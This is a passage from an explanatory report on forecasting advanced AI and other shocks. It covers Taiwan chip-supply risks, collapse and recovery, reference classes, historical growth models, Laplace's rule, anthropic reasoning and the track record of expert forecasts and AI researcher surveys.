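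Business leaders are more worried. In a survey of 100 global supply-chain executives, nearly half warned that China may use force against Taiwan before 2030 (何, 2026, *近半全球供應鏈高管示警 中國恐於2030年前對台動武*). The two views are compatible, because "military action" could mean a blockade or an attack on a small island, and the survey covers more years. The executives are not specialists in Chinese military planning, so their answers are better evidence of how businesses are preparing than of the probability of war.

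| Scenario | Source | Estimated loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | Bloomberg Economics | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output |
| Chinese blockade | Vision of Humanity | $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output |
| Loss of Taiwan's chips | Semiconductor Industry Association | 11% of American output |

The first estimate comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which adds that war does not appear imminent. An Arabic edition of the same report, *حرب الـ10 تريليونات دولار* ("The $10 trillion war"), gives losses of 11% for China, 6.6% for the United States and 23% for South Korea. The blockade estimate is from Vision of Humanity, a website about the economics of peace and conflict. The American trade association for chip makers produced the last figure in 2022, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.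 That figure is much higher than Bloomberg's for the United States, although it assumes a smaller conflict, and the association's members stood to gain from subsidies for American factories.

Sources also disagree about how many chips are at stake. Bloomberg Economics says Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that perform calculations. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips above 90%. They may define "advanced" differently. Either way, new factories elsewhere won't end the dependence on Taiwan soon. Jacobs reports that the United States will still have only about 10% of the world's chip production in 2030, and some chips made there have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of manufacture.

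An earlier Bloomberg model, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, estimated that a blockade would reduce production of smartphones and similar devices by 60%, and that a war would reduce it by 85% because it would also disrupt South Korean factories. The model assumed that production would fall in line with chip supply, which is pessimistic for the first few months, when manufacturers could use up their stocks of chips.

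If a war cut chip production, AI developers could keep using their existing chips, as they could after a solar storm that disabled only the chip factories. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips normally doubles every year, and a war cuts new supply to 15% of the first year's planned output in each of two years. The stock would grow by 30% over those two years, which normally takes about five months. If doubling resumed straight after the war, the stock would be about 1.6 years behind schedule. Better algorithms could make up part of the loss.

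If the war destroyed the factories, the delay would be longer, because skilled engineers and specialised machines are hard to replace. The following figures use the earlier forecast that rises by 6 points a year and assume, for illustration, a 20% chance of an early war.

| Delay caused by the war | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|
| No war | 60% |
| 1.6 years | 58% |
| 5 years | 54% |
| 10 years or more | 48% |

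The time it would take to rebuild Taiwan's chip factories could matter as much to the forecast as the probability of war, which is the focus of most public argument about Taiwan. War could also speed up AI development in some respects, if governments took over civilian data centres and spent heavily on military systems, as they did on the atomic bomb.

### Collapse and recovery

A shock would halt technology permanently only if it killed everyone or left survivors who could never rebuild an industrial society. Bostrom's completion conjecture makes an exception for this case.

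A temporary interruption doesn't change the chance that a technology eventually arrives. If that chance is 80%, a 50-year interruption leaves it at 80%, provided people can resume the work. It falls only if they never do. Suppose civilisation has a 2% chance of collapsing before the technology arrives, and a 90% chance of recovering if it does collapse. The chance of a permanent halt is then 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. For a government planning the next 20 years, however, a 500-year recovery is no different from a permanent halt.

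The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argue that humanity would probably rebuild even after a catastrophe that killed most people. Survivors would have domesticated crops, books and large amounts of refined metal in the ruins, none of which the first farmers had. People in several parts of the world also invented agriculture independently, which suggests that its invention didn't depend on a single piece of luck.

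The evidence is weaker for industry. The Industrial Revolution happened only once and then spread, so nobody can say how often a farming society would industrialise. It also relied on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. MacAskill considers the loss of easily accessible fossil fuels a serious obstacle to recovery. Past collapses were also regional, and neighbouring societies preserved much of the knowledge, but a global collapse would leave no such neighbours.

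Civilisation might also collapse and recover more than once. Let *p* be the chance that a civilisation develops the technology before it collapses, and *r* the chance that people recover from each collapse. If both stay the same every time, the chance that they eventually develop it is:

*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)*r*]

With an illustrative *p* of 50%, a 90% chance of recovery (*r*) gives a 91% chance of eventually developing the technology, and a 50% chance of recovery gives 67%. Repeated attempts help a great deal if recovery is likely. But if each civilisation uses up fuel that the next one needs, both *p* and *r* will fall with every attempt, and the formula will be too optimistic.

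## What can history say about a transition without precedent?

Forecasts of advanced AI, like forecasts of recovery after a collapse, are limited by how few similar cases there are in history. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years and people who expect the change to take decades both appeal to history, but they compare AI with different past events.

### The reference class problem

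A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new case to, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. To estimate a driver's accident risk, an insurer might look at other drivers in the same city. But the driver also belongs to many other groups, such as people of the same age or owners of the same car model, and each group has its own accident rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem.

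The choice of reference class makes a tolerable difference for insurers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that an insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used. The choice matters far more for AI. Freitas Groff (2023) used several reference classes to estimate the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. Different ways of combining and interpreting them gave answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,600-fold difference.

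Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no suitable reference class exists. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons, but they object to governments acting on forecasters' numerical estimates, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine.

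A wide range of estimates can still be informative. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected loss of 800,000 lives, so a government could take the risk seriously without settling on one reference class. But it would have to believe that the classes are relevant, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are.

### Two earlier transitions

The most ambitious comparison treats advanced AI as a possible successor to farming and industry. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of economic history into periods of steady growth. Hanson, an economist, inferred most of the early output from population estimates, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. He later gave round figures for these periods in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

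| Way of life | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous period | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 when Hanson wrote |

If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's forecast in IEEE Spectrum was a week to a month, which fits better with the six-year doubling time that his preferred model gives for industry. He thought machines able to do most human mental work were the most likely cause, because human labour is the scarcest resource in the economy.

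Two speed-ups are a very small sample. Suppose there will be a third, and all three come from the same distribution. The third is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest, so the chance that it falls between the earlier two, 60-fold and 250-fold, is one in three. In general, the chance that the next case falls within the range of *n* earlier ones is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

Even the number of periods depends on the model. When Hanson simply added the periods together, he needed an extra one between farming and industry, in which the economy doubled every 58 years. His preferred model let the old and new economies help or displace each other, and didn't need the extra period. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. But the simple sum gave possible doubling times for the next period of about three weeks to four years, while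 the preferred model gave one to two and a half weeks.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson obtained dates from 1963 to 2162 under different assumptions about how long a period lasts, and three of those dates had already passed when he wrote. He also tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000 and the model he preferred predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

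Hanson acknowledges that the evidence is thin. In the abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within a century. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on early farmers and everyone before them "pretty poor".

### Or one long acceleration?

David Roodman, whose work on solar storms appeared earlier, sees the same history as a single acceleration. In an article for Open Philanthropy, he observes that the world economy has on average grown faster as it got larger. He set out his model in a discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. If *y* is output and *g* its growth rate, then:

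*g* = *s* × *yᴮ*

Here *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *B* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output reaches infinity after 1/(*Bg*) years, where *g* is today's growth rate. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE. At an illustrative growth rate of 3% a year, output would become infinite in about 61 years.

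Output cannot become infinite, so the pattern must break at some point, as it has before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but about 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this forecast to show how easily people mistake a period of acceleration for a permanent law. Economic growth has also slowed. According to Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy doubled in the 15 years to 1975, then took 20 years to double again, and longer after that.

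When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He therefore accepts that growth may have come in jumps, as Hanson thinks. Garfinkel favours an account in which growth within each era was irregular but stayed below a rough upper limit. Better data on the centuries before the Industrial Revolution could help settle this, since a long build-up would support Roodman's view and a sharp break would support Hanson's.

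Both patterns are good evidence that the world economy could grow much faster than it has in living memory. A farmer in 1700 could have thought it impossible for output to double in 15 years, and would have been wrong. But neither pattern shows that another speed-up is due or gives a reliable date for one, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent slowdown.

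### Counting the years without success

Another approach, the rule of succession, uses only the number of years that people have tried and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, given only that it had always risen before. Under the rule, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start.

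After *n* failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To find the chance that the next *m* years all fail, we multiply:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + 1 + *m*).

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from then to 2026 gives 70 years without AGI and a 10/81, or 12%, chance of reaching it in the next ten. But we could also start in 2012, when a deep neural network won a leading image-recognition contest and researchers turned to the methods they use now. That leaves only 14 years without AGI and raises the chance to 10/25, or 40%. Both counts assume that nobody has built AGI yet, which some people would dispute, since OpenAI greeted its Astra model in September 2026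 with talk of an "AGI era".

The rule also gives absurd results when people have only just started trying. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure would be 99%. The rule ignores everything else people know. Inventors have been trying to build perpetual-motion machines for about 800 years, so the rule gives them a 1.2% chance of success in the next decade, although the laws of physics make such machines impossible.

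Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with a more plausible figure, based on other technologies. If that figure is 1/*N*, and his other usual settings stay the same, the chance of success in the next *m* years is:

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
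|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With Davidson's figures, the starting date matters much less. Under the formula, someone who began by giving AGI a 1 in 300 chance would lower that only to 1 in 370 after 70 years without success. For anyone who expected AGI to be hard, those 70 years are weak evidence that it remains far away.

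The arbitrary choice is now the first-year chance. Davidson favours 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He drew on four reference classes. One was ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had deliberately pursued, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

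He also tried treating each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of each year, as a trial. Rapid growth in computing produces many such trials each year, which raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. He then combined several versions, using weights he chose by intuition, and reached 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's report, objected that the method is useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson had already argued that the trials need not be real, because the results depend on the inputs and not on describing research as a series of trials. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the forecast is still only as good as the judgements behind the inputs.

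Davidson's most important omission is how close existing systems are to AGI, which he left out deliberately so that other evidence could later adjust the forecast. In 2021 he thought this made his short-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were much less capable than AGI. Now that AI systems can find unknown security flaws and do part of their developers' research, the omission could just as easily make the estimates too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) concludes only that the method makes AGI within this century at least plausible.

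### Can anyone predict a discovery?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued on logical grounds that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because anyone who knew it would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, later illustrated the point with the wheel. Anyone who predicted its invention in detail would have to describe a wheel, and would thereby have invented it.

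Popper accepted some social forecasts, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. His argument also doesn't rule out predicting the rate of progress without knowing what the discoveries will be. Moore's law held for decades, although the engineers who relied on it did not yet know how to make the chips it predicted.

A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the computing power of future AI systems, and perhaps some of their test scores, without contradicting Popper's argument. The argument is a stronger objection to confident claims about safety, because whether people will be able to control superintelligent AI depends partly on methods nobody has invented and weaknesses nobody has found. It applies equally to confident predictions of disaster and of success.

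### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor may reject base rates for extinction, but they draw heavily on history to predict how quickly AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He argues that products take time to develop and spread, so rapid progress in AI laboratories does not guarantee equally rapid change elsewhere.

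Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s. The economist Paul David attributed the delay to factory layout. A steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners who only swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers were likewise common in American offices by the 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

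We can consistently use these cases while rejecting base rates for extinction, because many technologies have spread through many economies but none has ever wiped out humanity. Applying them to AI still requires a judgment that AI belongs with electricity and computers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. A technology that spreads slowly for ten years could still do something in the eleventh that no earlier technology could.

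The comparison with electricity depends on people having to reorganise their work, but AI might do some of that reorganising itself. AI can also have large effects inside the companies that build it before most of the economy has adapted, and those who expect the fastest change base their argument on this possibility.

### The case for an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI much faster than human researchers could. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because computing capacity grows 2.5-fold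 and each calculation achieves about ten times as much.

At that rate, AI research effort equal to 1% of the human total would grow to 25% after one year and more than six times the human total after two. The pace of research would then change suddenly, even if existing trends continued without accelerating.

Thorstad offers five reasons for doubt, including that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding money and people as its research productivity fell 18-fold.

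These figures show that diminishing returns are powerful, but not that they would prevent an explosion. If progress in chips is proportional to research effort, making the progress of 1971 to 2014 ten times as fast would have required ten times the 1971 effort at the start and 180 times by the end. Effort that grew 25-fold a year would reach 180 times its original level in about 19 months.

That calculation assumes that extra thinking can replace everything else that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. The calculation also assumes that the growth continues. They estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as power supply.

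Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that an intelligence explosion is extraordinary enough to deserve a low initial probability. How extraordinary it looks depends on the reference class. Nothing like it has happened in the past century, but a tenfold increase in the pace of progress would be smaller than either of Hanson's speed-ups.

The two sides are also partly discussing different claims. Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than any human, and he leaves aside weaker economic claims, which he considers worth taking seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade does not require intelligence to grow without limit, so it could come true even if Thorstad is right. The best test would be whether AI companies make faster progress as AI does more of their research,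 or just spend more to maintain the same pace.

### What counts as an "outside view"?

In arguments like these, people often claim to be taking the "outside view". For the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, this meant forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. Someone planning a kitchen renovation, for example, would ask how long other renovations took. This often works well, because people tend to underestimate delays in their own projects.

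Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had come to use the phrase for much more than forecasting from a reference class. They also used it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, making a loose analogy, or dismissing a claim because it sounded strange. The evidence for using a good reference class does not support all these habits, but they gain prestige from the shared name. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the actual method.

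Roodman gives a similar warning in the discussion of Garfinkel's review. His smooth curve, Hanson's separate periods and a comparison with the growth of bacteria are all arguably outside views, so we can't use the label to choose between them. Kokotajlo's advice is easy to follow and often exposes a weak argument. "The outside view says AI will be fine" sounds like a statistical finding, but when it is restated as "Most past predictions of catastrophe were wrong, so this one probably is too", we can ask which predictions, how many there were, and whether anyone would be here to count them if one had come true.

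### Is survival evidence of safety?

Humanity's survival so far is good evidence about old dangers. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000-year history of our species to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

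A short record provides much weaker evidence. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without one being used would still be 44%. If it were 3%, the chance would be 8%. So the record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is compatible with a 1% risk, which would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war over the next century.

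Humanity's long survival is little evidence that it would survive a danger that has not existed before. People survived for 200,000 years without superintelligent AI, just as they survived until 1945 without nuclear weapons. That record shows that humans are resilient in some ways, but not how they would fare against something more intelligent than themselves.

Some philosophers think the record is misleading even for old dangers, because nobody could observe a past in which everyone had died. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this the "anthropic shadow". Suppose a catastrophe has a probability *P* of happening, and humans survive it with probability *Q*. Among all the possible histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

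*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this share is only 9%. Survivors who estimated the danger from how often it appeared in their own past would put it at 9%, when it was 50%.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disputes that this creates a bias. He argues that people's existence is itself part of the evidence, and that they were less likely to exist if the danger was high. An older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie makes this view more intuitive. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still have good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

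Whether survival counts as evidence can make a large difference to estimates of risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is either 50% or 1% a century, and both are equally likely at first. After two centuries of survival, someone who counts survival as evidence should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 20%. Someone who doesn't should leave it at 50%. The firing squad example is a good reason to count survival. But the dispute matters little for AI, because there have been almost no years of exposure to learn from.

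### Mechanisms, lags and ranges

Even when base rates fail, history can still show how one thing causes another. Knowing the cause of a past event is more useful than noticing a resemblance to it, because people can check whether the same conditions hold in the new case. For example, electricity spread slowly through factories because owners had to rebuild them. A similar delay is likely where a company must redesign its work before it can benefit from AI, but the comparison gives little reason to expect one where AI can take over a task without other changes.

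The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how the opposite danger could arise, with events moving faster than people can think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the 13-day crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier. The lesson applies to AI if leaders have to make dangerous decisions with less time to consider them, whether or not AI resembles nuclear missiles.

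Economists have also measured how long technologies take to spread. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, from railways to MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about a decade for the internet, and newer technologies generally spread faster. They estimated that differences in adoption between countries accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

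These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country. Most people there can take much longer to start using it. The lags are a reasonable starting point for predicting when poorer countries will share the benefits of a new technology. But a technology can threaten everyone while very few people have it, as when only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, so the lags don't help predict how soon a technology will become dangerous.

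Finally, past cases can suggest a range of outcomes. With 15 technologies, the formula used earlier for Hanson's speed-ups gives an 88% chance that the next one's average lag falls within the range of the others, compared with 33% for two cases. But this assumes the new technology comes from the same distribution. Lags have steadily shortened, which is a reason to expect the next one to fall near the short end of the range or below it, and a technology that could help install itself might spread even faster.

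## How reliable are expert forecasts and expert assurances?

When there is no close precedent, governments usually turn to experts, who may forecast what people will build and when, or assure them that something is safe. Anyone can check a forecast for the year 2000 once that year arrives, but assurances are harder to check. If physicists put the chance of an experiment causing a disaster at one in a billion when it was really one in a thousand, the experiment would almost certainly end safely, and nobody would notice their mistake.

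### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. He later recalled that it annoyed him, and that while crossing a London street he realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it released two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

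Rutherford was right that the method he was discussing would not produce useful power, although people often tell this as the story of an expert proved wrong within a day. In the experiments he was describing, physicists fired particles at atoms, nearly always missed, and used far more energy than they released. Szilard had thought of a different method and did not know whether it would work. He applied for a patent in 1934 without having found a suitable element, and one of his main candidates, beryllium, turned out to be useless for the purpose. Nobody knew that uranium atoms could split until December 1938, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942.

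Rutherford's expertise made him an excellent judge of the methods he knew, but he was wrong to extend his judgment to all possible methods. Those include methods that depend on future discoveries, which Popper argued cannot be predicted scientifically.

A single famous failure doesn't show how often experts fail. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with supporters listing a few successes and skeptics a few failures. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts, so he commissioned a more systematic check.

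### Checking old forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts, each made for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Researchers could verify 435 of them. A forecast with a single target date counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of that date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By this standard, 37% of the technology forecasts were correct, compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

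| Forecasting method | Forecasts checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

The low score for expert opinion is weak evidence about experts in general, because 60 of the 61 forecasts came from a single study, published by the RAND Corporation in 1964. It is good evidence about that study, but many of the study's predictions were vague. One was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just several common ones. Another was that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

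Mullins reports that every method was more accurate than random guessing, which would supposedly be right 21% of the time. The statistical test doesn't support that claim, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. Muehlhauser also finds the 21% figure unconvincing. A random guess makes sense when there is a fixed list of answers, such as whether a president will still be in office next year, but nobody gave these forecasters such a list.

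*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-authored, was more favourable to experts. It found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Rutherford was wrong about whether something could happen at all, so his case is not typical of this pattern.

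Fye and colleagues also found that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Mullins found no such difference between forecasts of ten years and those of more than 20, but the 30% rule may have hidden one, because it allows a 30-year forecast to be nine years out.

In both studies, forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But researchers can measure an error in timing only if the event has happened, so this comparison leaves out predictions of things that never arrive, which are more seriously over-optimistic. The even split therefore doesn't rule out a bias toward optimism.

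*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and accuracy varied widely between fields. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book under different rules and scored 38% of them as correct.

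These percentages don't show how good the forecasters were, because that also depends on how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed to be 50% sure, but not for someone who claimed to be 90% sure, and Muehlhauser found that past forecasters rarely gave a number. Most also had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, not even the people involved in the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the results.

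### Forecasts with probabilities

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters to estimate the probability that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2022.

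They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same forecast every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
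| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how often change would occur overall, but not where. Both the specialists and the other forecasters did better. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders, where everyone's accuracy also declined faster with time.

A plausible explanation is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can interpret, whereas borders often change after a sudden war or political collapse. But the samples were tiny. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The questions also concerned the spread of an existing weapon, which is easier to predict than an invention, so the results give limited reason to trust forecasts of AGI.

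### Forecasts of AI

A more recent test, a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, included questions about AI. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were subject specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts with the answers to 38 questions, which were known by mid-2025. Both groups had given low probabilities to the progress in AI that occurred.

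| What AI achieved | Chance according to superforecasters | Chance according to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

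Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so the errors in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

The same superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast for that year was $4.50, and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the specialists' was 600,000. Experts don't seem to consistently underestimate new technology, so a government can't correct their forecasts by always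 moving them in the same direction.

Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over that rule. Extending trends also worked well in Mullins's study and is a good starting point for a forecast. However, many of the tournament questions concerned slow changes or rare events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules.

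In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do on tests, so these results don't show that experts are also underestimating how fast AI will change jobs or the economy, which depends on how quickly people adopt it.

A good short-term record also doesn't identify who is right about catastrophe. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The participants had incentives to persuade each other, so unfamiliarity with the other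 side's arguments doesn't by itself explain why they still disagreed.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

Surveys reach many more experts than tournaments do, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Assuming science continued without disruption, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When they were asked instead about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

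The two questions differ, but a machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job. A gap of 69 years is hard to explain unless the wording led people to think about different things. "Tasks" may make people think of what a machine can do in a laboratory, and "occupations" of individual jobs that seem hard to automate.

The dates had also changed quickly. A 2022 survey of 738 researchers gave 2060 for the first question, 13 years later than the 2023 survey, and 2164 for the second. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave researchers a good reason to revise their forecasts. Still, if a year of news can move a forecast by 13 years, another year might too.

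The answers about disaster have the same problem. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause that outcome, and its median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. A larger sample would not remove this inconsistency. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but a government can't use it to determine whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

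### Three safety assessments

Physicists have had to give assurances about experiments that might, in theory, have destroyed the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to colleagues planning the atomic bomb that an explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the heat from each fusion set off more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

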